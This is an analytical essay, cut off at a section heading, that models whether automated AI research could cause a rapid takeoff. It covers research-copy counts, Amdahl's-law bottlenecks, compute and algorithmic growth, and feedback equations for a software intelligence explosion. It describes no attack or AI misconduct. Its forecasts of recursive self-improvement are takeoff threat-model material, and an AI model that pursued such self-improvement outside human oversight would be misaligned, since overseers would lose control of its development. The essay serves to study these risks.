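Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models working on a set of AI research tasks wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. The number of tokens in a day's work could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

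The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research skills will cost about as much to run as today's systems. They might cost much more, because larger models need more computation per token and hard problems may take longer reasoning. Even at a hundred times today's running cost, the range would still be 20,000 to 2 million copies. The cost would have to be around ten thousand times higher than today's before the copies no longer outnumbered the human staff.

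Running costs also fall quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, a system that was a hundred times too expensive would become affordable in eight months to a little over two years. The first expert-level AI researcher might be too expensive to use widely, in which case the AI workforce would grow over months instead of appearing all at once.

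The estimate is generous in two other ways. It assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research and none on paying customers. It also counts the tokens that models wrote in eight hours, but an AI may need more than that to match a human expert's day of work.

A workforce a thousand times larger would not do research a thousand times as fast, because people and AI copies duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers still matter, since progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers, since the next nine thousand usually add less than the first thousand did. Chan and colleagues also concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be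 able to replace one genius. If so, better AI would add something that more copies of the old AI could not, and output would depend even more steeply on ability.

AI Impacts raises the more basic objection that almost any software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines as soon as somebody has written it, but this doesn't greatly improve the world's ability to play music, because those machines already had a slightly worse player. Similarly, the first AI able to replace a researcher would take over chips already running millions of copies of a slightly worse AI.

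A slightly less capable AI system can produce far less research if it needs people to give it tasks and check its results. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers and each can supervise ten copies. It can use at most 20,000 copies, however many chips it owns. If the next version needs no supervision, the laboratory can use millions, although the AI has improved only a little. In practice the need for supervision would probably shrink gradually, with one person overseeing a hundred copies and later a thousand. The useful workforce would then grow steeply but without a jump, at a rate that depends on how quickly the remaining human work disappears.

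### The last human tasks

If AI makes a share *f* of the work in a 100-day research project instantaneous, while the rest continues at human speed, the project takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days. The speed-up is therefore 1/(1 − *f*), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

| Share of work automated | Days remaining out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
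| 95% | 5 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

If AI takes over one percentage point of the work each month, research reaches twice its original speed after 50 months, ten times after 90 months, and a hundred times after 99 months. The step from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the speed, as the first 50 points did together. Each point increases the speed by more than the one before because it is a larger share of the work that remains.

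Automation may not advance evenly, however. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same formula but assumes that the automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The share approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it. With this curve the speed-up takes a simple form:

speed-up = 1 + (*E*/*E*₅₀)^*v*

Here *E* is effective compute, *E*₅₀ is the amount at which AI automates half the work, and *v* measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. METR's values for *v* run from about 0.24 to 0.67, so once AI does most of the work, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies research speed by about 1.7 to 4.6.

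On these assumptions the speed-up never rises abruptly towards infinity. Going from 50 to 99 per cent automation, which raises the speed-up from 2 to 100, takes about a thousand times more effective compute if *v* is at the high end and about 240 million times more if it is at the low end. A thousandfold increase could happen in a few years of fast progress, while needing a 240-million-fold increase would make the rise very gradual. METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses, so the formula alone is little guide to how sudden the rise would be.

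In the AI Futures Model, the curve for the share of coding that AI automates levels off at 105 per cent, so AI automates all coding at a definite level of ability. At that level, a curve that levelled off at 100 per cent would have reached only about 95 per cent. If automated work took no time, coding would speed up by a factor of 21 on the lower curve and infinitely on the higher one. The speed-up for research as a whole stays finite in the model because automated tasks still take some time and coding is only part of research. Nobody has observed the top few percentage points of either curve, and METR finds the choice of 105 per cent somewhat arbitrary.

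Any work that AI can't speed up limits how much the whole project can speed up. If 5 per cent of a project must go at its old pace, perhaps because researchers are waiting for a model to train, the project can never go more than 20 times as fast. Automated work also takes time. If AI does 99 per cent of a project at ten times human speed, and the rest goes at its old pace, the project goes about nine times as fast, rather than the hundred times it would reach if the automated work took no time.

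METR's version also assumes that people move freely to whatever AI can't yet do. A programmer can probably switch from writing code to checking it. But if the only remaining task is choosing research directions, most programmers may be bad at it, and freeing their time won't help much.

It is plausible that AI will acquire research taste last, since many people expect it to be the hardest part of research to automate. METR is less sure that taste is a separate skill and treats its early stages as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. If METR is right, AI would acquire taste gradually, along with its other skills. If taste does come last, then at about the same time the AI would overtake the best human judgement, the laboratory would no longer need people to supervise the AI's copies, and no slow task would remain.

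By the time an AI matches people at the last research tasks, it would be far better than them at most others, because it would have matched them at those long before. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to use. It replies that people can usually combine a new technology with human work, and so benefit from its strengths before it can replace anyone. Researchers already do this with AI, but it is inefficient when an AI that works in seconds has to wait hours for a person, a delay that full automation would remove.

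### When the slowest tasks set the pace

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a more general model, which many people would read as a case against rapid acceleration. Research in his model consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress is an average of their outputs. The result depends on the type of average. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and one of them improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic average, which gives much more weight to low values, only approaches 2. The parameter θ sets the type of average. It is 1 for the ordinary average and −1 for the harmonic one, and lower values mean stronger bottlenecks.

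With θ at −1, even unlimited intelligence may speed up research surprisingly little. Jones assumes that a third of research spending now goes on machines and other non-human inputs. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do half of those tasks, and the rest still needed equipment like microscopes and particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

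Automating more tasks without improving the machines doesn't speed up research much either. Suppose machines currently do half of all research tasks for that third of the money. If they took over the remaining tasks with their current advantage over people, research would again speed up by a factor of 2.25.

The two kinds of progress are much more powerful together. If infinitely capable machines took over 25 per cent of the tasks that humans now do, research could go up to 4 times as fast. If they took over 90 per cent, it could go up to 225 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives only a tenfold speed-up for 90 per cent automation, so this supposedly pessimistic model is more optimistic near full automation.

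The difference arises because Jones lets the laboratory move its budget to the tasks that humans still do. Automating 90 per cent of the human tasks leaves a tenth as many, and the laboratory can then spend ten times as much on each. Multiplied together, these two effects give a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from perfecting the tasks that machines already did. The calculation assumes that ten times the staff get ten times as much done on a single task, which is optimistic for work like choosing a research direction.

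Jones's model therefore supports the late, steep rise, provided that AI takes over most of the work. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to automate slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it automates 60 per cent of them, the machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80 per cent, they would have to become about 10 times as productive. So the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does those it can already do.

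The evidence that θ is near −1 comes mostly from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median estimate was about −1. That study looked at differences between the people on research teams, and AI might combine with people differently. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own field. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. Economics has sped up far less than that because other tasks hold it back.

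New tools can also create new work for people. Particle physicists have far more computing power than they once had, but humans still do a large share of the important tasks. This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend the automated share smoothly to 99 per cent. A laboratory might automate 90 per cent of today's research tasks, only for its staff to spend their days on tasks that didn't exist before, such as supervising AI agents. The late surge happens only if AI takes over new tasks faster than they appear.

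How far this applies to AI research is uncertain. Jones names pure mathematics and software design as fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, so superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, the need for experiments would limit progress. AI research shares features with both groups, since its experiments need scarce chips but no telescopes or patients.

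### Growth spurts

AI will probably also be better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows again.

Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI helps improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, which makes the whole job 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9 per cent. However much AI improves that process, the whole job can't become more than twice as efficient.

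Economists describe this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. At the start, a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of the first process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.5. After the first tenfold improvement in that process, the elasticity is about 0.09. The feedback from better AI to better research therefore weakens, even if AI keeps improving the first process at the same rate.

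A spurt can also end because a process reaches its natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can improve only by a factor of two. Other algorithms have become thousands of times more efficient and may still improve a great deal.

Spurts of progress are most likely where checking whether a change worked takes little time or compute. An AI can find out within minutes whether a new kernel runs faster, so it can try thousands of versions. A new architecture, meaning the basic design of a model, may require an expensive training run to test. An early burst of progress could therefore come mainly from work like speeding up kernels and be little evidence of whether AI can design better architectures.

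Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI becomes extremely good at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as much at other valuable work. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Progress in algorithmic efficiency might then accelerate for some time while the resulting systems remained mediocre at tasks where good data is scarce or success is hard to measure. Research output would rise steeply by one measure, but AI's general ability would not go far beyond the human level.

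Whether a spurt turns into a takeoff depends partly on timing. If the early gains make AI good enough to work on the harder process before improvements to the easier one run out, a second spurt begins as the first fades, and the two may look like one long acceleration. Otherwise, progress slows towards the rate at which people can improve the harder process themselves.

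## How quickly scaling carries AI through the human range

A steep rise in research output near the human level produces a hard takeoff only if AI gets through that level quickly. The argument therefore requires ordinary growth in compute and software to take systems from the level of a weak researcher to that of the best in a short time, even before AI helps with the research. Under METR's formula for automation, raising the automated share of research work from 50 to 99 per cent takes about a thousand times more effective compute with the most favourable parameter value and 240 million times more with the least favourable.

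### Growth in compute and software

Training compute for the most capable language models of their time has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year, and one of its earlier analyses recommended four to five times as the summary figure. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, which together multiply compute by about 5.2 a year.

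Estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree much more. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of threefold growth a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process. Epoch AI estimates about sixfold. The estimates differ partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually credit it with whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures affects the estimate. Those figures are uncertain for models since 2024.

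The low and high estimates together imply that effective compute grows between 12-fold and 50-fold a year. At those rates, a thousandfold increase takes between 1.8 and 2.8 years, and a 240-million-fold increase takes between five and eight. Scaling alone could bring AI through the last stretch of automation in two or three years if METR's favourable value is right, but doing so within months would require the feedback loop.

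Some of the growth in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on the growth in compute, because many of the new methods help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Over five years, the first rate compounds to about an eightfold improvement and the second to nearly a hundredfold.

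Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If both equal 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only *A* to 1,000 leaves capability unchanged, because the smaller value is still 100. Raising *T* to 1,000 as well increases capability to a million. A laboratory in this position could discover much better algorithms and gain no capability until it had more chips for training.

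A less discouraging explanation is that developers found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large training runs. A developer with a fixed supply of compute would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the growth rates which explanation is right, but it hardly matters while compute keeps growing, because the faster frontier rate applies either way.

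### A straight line on the capabilities index

Any single benchmark, or standard test, is a poor guide to years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the statistical method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The method assigns each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

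*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the method makes no assumption about how compute affects performance. Even so, the scores form nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope at about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, whatever the starting level.

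That slope is probably too high. At 6.5, fivefold growth in compute alone would add 10.5 points a year. The best score has lately risen by 14 points a year, so software would account for only a 1.7-fold annual gain, well below every estimate for frontier models cited above. The published estimates fit the recent rise only if the slope is between about 3.5 and 5. The slope may be too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison between models attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

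The index can rise in a straight line while another measure, such as a benchmark score, rises very steeply. Epoch AI uses S-shaped curves to convert index values back into benchmark scores, and on a steep curve a few index points change the score a lot. Suppose a model five points below a benchmark's difficulty scores 12 per cent and one five points above it scores 88 per cent. At 14 points a year, frontier models would gain those ten points in under nine months.

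If each point on a capability index makes an AI laboratory 5 per cent more productive, a year's progress of 14 points doubles its research output. If AI then reaches the range where it takes over the last research tasks done by humans, and each point adds 20 per cent, the same 14 points multiply output thirteenfold. The index would rise at its usual rate at first and accelerate only once the extra research had produced better models.

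Epoch AI accordingly suggests watching the index for acceleration as a sign that AI is improving itself. The index has already accelerated once, though, apparently because of reasoning models rather than self-improvement. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, while models without this ability advanced by only 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, a separate straight line for each type of model did best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the growth rate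 is uncertain.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI notes that developers haven't trained their models for conditions like these, but that only about a year of earlier data exists for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

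### Longer tasks

Growth in time horizons has sped up over the same period. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the recent doubling time was about four months, compared with the 6.8 months given earlier. The AI Futures Project found that growth remained rapid in early 2026. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires about three years at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one.

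Chan and colleagues write that in AI research, the best systems could complete tasks of only a few seconds in 2023 and can now complete tasks that take experts hours to days. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. A four-month doubling time gives about the same date, because going from one day's work to forty takes a little over five doublings, or 21 months from the autumn of 2026.

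It is less clear what length of task would be enough. Kokotajlo wonders whether full automation of coding needs an 80 per cent horizon of one month or of a hundred years. Those are about ten doublings apart, so the choice between them shifts the date by more than three years at the faster pace and by almost six at the slower one.

He also lists several defects in the test. The people who set the human times for long tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the short ones, so a "ten-hour" task may be harder than its length suggests. The way METR fits its curve can give a model a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks. Long tasks are also expensive to build, since METR has to pay people to complete them. Kokotajlo feared that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, about when it would become most important to know whether they were still growing at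 a steady rate.

He thought the recent speed-up was probably temporary. In 2024 companies began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. They could increase this compute very quickly because it started as a small part of the training total. Once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. A return to the older trend would weaken the argument, because AI would take longer to pass through the human range.

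### From chess to mathematics

AI Impacts (2020) collected past cases of AI improving from weak human performance to the best human performance, and in most of them progress was slow.

| Skill | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
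| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Image recognition is the most encouraging case for a fast crossing. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the test allowed five guesses at what each one showed. Computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Go programs, by contrast, spent most of their history within the human range. They took at most 19 years from the first attempt to reach beginner level, then over 30 more to reach superhuman play in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

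These cases fit AI Impacts' general view that the human range is wide. In its discussion of discontinuities, AI Impacts says people are unlikely to be very close to one another in ability in any real sense, though it would reconsider if the range turned out to be very narrow in some important kind of thinking. The eye-disease case suggests that even a narrow slice of the range can take a long time to cross. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it.

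The number of years AI takes to cross the human range is a poor measure of the range's width when inputs grow at different speeds. If the computing power behind chess programs doubled every two years, it grew about 33 million-fold in fifty years. At today's fivefold annual growth in compute, the same increase takes about eleven years. The timelines for games also start with beginners, whereas the takeoff argument starts with someone who can already do research. Both corrections shorten the expected time, but neither brings it down to months.

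*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates how quickly research taste improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range on a variety of measures. The estimated improvement is less dramatic than the same forecasters had implicitly assumed in their earlier *AI 2027* model. The paper attributes to this change most of the reduction in how strongly taste alone drives takeoff in its model. A reader who worked through the sensitivity analysis found that the time from automated coding to superintelligence depends very heavily on this estimate, even though it comes from skills other than research.

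Mathematics is a more recent and much faster case. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, including mathematics. The best score in the paper that introduced it (Phan et al., January 2025) was 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but tools are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

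In 2026 AI went on to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

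These results came less than two years after the 8 per cent score, so in at least one demanding intellectual skill, AI has gone from weak to better than the best human work at about the speed the argument needs. But the improvement was uneven, and a model can be far above any mathematician on some problems while making no progress on most. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts OpenAI posted in October contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent.

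### Where checking costs an experiment

AI research resembles mathematics in some ways. Much of it consists of code and formulas, and good results can often be measured with a number. The main difference is the resources needed to find out whether an idea works.

A computer can check a formal proof without any experiment. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Because these checks use few resources, a model can try thousands of approaches, as it does with kernels, and its developer can use the successes and failures to train the next model. Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of fast, verifiable feedback.

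They think it could carry over to AI research, because AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. That is true of kernels but not of ideas that need a training run to test. If a typical run costs $2,000 of computing time, trying 10,000 ideas costs $20 million, and a small run may not show whether an idea works at full scale. What happened in mathematics in 2025 and 2026 is therefore good evidence about the parts of AI research with cheap tests, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

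Mathematicians had also stated the famous problems precisely, decades before any AI tried them, whereas a laboratory researcher often has to work out what the problem is. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

AI could still cross the human range quickly. A model that can run quick, small experiments might need judgement only occasionally, and people can supply that judgement until models can. But if research ability follows the path of mathematics, the parts that depend on slow or compute-heavy feedback should still arrive later.

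### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues model this unevenness by splitting AI capability into narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy. AI needs only narrow capability to speed up AI research.

Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to it, and on whether that amount shrinks. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in six weeks. If every doubling raised broad ability by 10 per cent, broad ability would accelerate too. But if the first doubling raised it by 10 per cent, the second by 5 and the third by 2.5, broad ability would grow by about 1.6 per cent a month throughout. People outside the laboratory would then see the same steady improvement as before, even though efficiency was rising faster and faster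 inside it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a decline could come from the shortage of good data in many fields, and broad ability would then lag. Some evidence from late 2026 points the same way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index. The index therefore overstates how close these models are to replacing a person, at least in that kind of job.

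A narrow acceleration could become a broad one. A system that was only good at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from a handful of examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would quickly make up for scarce data. Chan and colleagues point out that without such a discovery, AI might be superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

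### If growth in compute slows

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely unless the supply of chips grows faster than it does now. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have been growing their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A developer whose compute grew fivefold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold would double its share every year. Starting from 5 per cent, it would need the entire supply after a little over four years.

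Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' growth to become more closely tied to total chip production within a few years. Producing chips faster would be very expensive, and capital spending on AI is already close to a trillion dollars a year. If that spending grew as fast as training costs do, 3.5-fold a year, it would exceed US GDP in under three years.

Another source of growth, longer training runs, is running out. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster to compensate. New data centres also need power and land. One that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years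 to build, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

Data could run short at about the same time. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One view, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, is that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered text and better practice material. If so, part of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency was a one-time gain, since a developer can throw out the bad text only once. The opposing view is that most new methods get more out of the same data. Practice material for reinforcement learning may also be easier to expand than internet text, particularly if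 AI systems help design it.

The effect of slower growth depends mostly on what happens to software. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take without AI feedback. That is the increase needed under METR's most favourable value.

| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 years |
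| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 years |
| None | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

Halving the growth factor for compute, from 5 to 2.5, delays the crossing by less than a year if software keeps its pace. A complete halt in compute growth is much more serious, especially if the methods being discovered need ever larger training runs. The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small-scale progress as a guess at the progress that would remain. A laboratory working at today's scale with a fixed number of chips might progress faster than that, or, under Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula, might eventually stop making progress.

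Even if AI approaches human level slowly, the last stage could still be fast. In the AI Futures model, takeoffs that start later tend to be slower, partly because compute is growing less quickly by then. Kokotajlo suspects that later takeoffs could instead be faster, because chips would keep accumulating in the meantime and the first methods to reach the necessary level would probably use them wastefully. An AI able to do research would then have an enormous amount of hardware to run on and large inefficiencies to remove.

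## When AI research feeds back into AI progress

When AI systems make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, which can then look for further improvements. But each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find. This feedback loop speeds up or fades depending on which effect is stronger.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the model, a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, which can run one AI researcher at first. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, and the outcome depends on how many more.

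| | Papers needed for the first, second and third doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Research still accelerates in the last one because the workforce doubles each time, while the number of papers needed for the next doubling rises by only half. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out acceleration. The feedback loop slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

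### The growth equation

Economists use a more general version of this model, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. (He is not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research bottlenecks came up earlier.) With the constant left out, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research effort, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which *A* is rising. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, such as 5 per cent a month:

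growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

The number λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

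While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore set *E* equal to *A* times a constant. The equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The usual way to state the condition is with the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. A fully automated loop accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the toy model, where λ is 1, *r* is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.6 in the fading one. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, so his values aren't comparable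 with these.)

### Tenfold speed in 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software progress, and that the next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on. After about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. No single step is a jump, and only about four doublings happen in the first year.

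The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on their separate values. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.50, *r* would still be about 1.4, but the exponent would be 0.20. Each doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the last, and tenfold speed would take about 31 months. A λ of 0.70 is also easier to believe than one of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the underlying estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, though they hope that the ratio is more reliable than either number alone.

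On the other hand, the example leaves out any immediate speedup from automation, even though the company has just gained a workforce of perhaps millions. If that workforce made research ten times as fast from the first day, every interval would be a tenth as long. The first doubling would take two weeks, and research would reach a hundred times today's speed in less than two months.

### A burst that fades

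In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the initial speed-up from automation from any acceleration that follows. A large initial speed-up can produce the kind of brief acceleration described earlier, even in a loop with *r* below 1.

Suppose full automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast, so the first doubling takes 0.45 months instead of 4.5. If β is still 1.01 but λ is 0.70, then *r* is about 0.7, the exponent is −0.31, and each doubling takes 1.24 times as long as the last. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

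| Time since full automation | Doublings of *A* so far | Time needed at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6.7 | 2.5 years |
| 12 months | 9.3 | 3.5 years |
| 24 months | 12.2 | 4.6 years |

In the first year after automation, the laboratory makes about nine doublings, compared with 2.7 at the old pace. Progress slows throughout that year and returns to its pre-automation speed after about 17 months. But by then the laboratory has made progress that would have taken about four years at the old pace, much of it in the first few months.

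It would also be hard to tell at the start whether the loop was fading. After one month, this laboratory would have completed 2.0 doublings, compared with 2.8 under Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and the same tenfold start. Uncertainty in measuring algorithmic efficiency could easily hide that gap, yet during the second month the accelerating loop would get far ahead of the fading one.

Forethought gives a similar example, starting from the premise that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and that automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Five doublings, a roughly 30-fold improvement, still take a little under a year. Forethought compares this with the yearly improvement of today's best AI systems, which includes gains from new chips and higher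 spending. In the example, the chips are fixed and the systems being improved can already do all AI research. If *r* were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63 per cent as long as the one before, and the fifth would take less than five days.

How much progress a fading burst produces depends heavily on the size of the initial speed-up. If automation only doubled the speed of research, the first year in the illustration would contain 3.8 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the old pace. That would be noticeable, but hardly an explosion. With λ at 0.70, a tenfold speed-up requires 27 times as much research effort. That seems modest compared with millions of AI copies, but only if the copies can replace researchers at every task and have enough chips for their experiments.

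### Evidence from other industries

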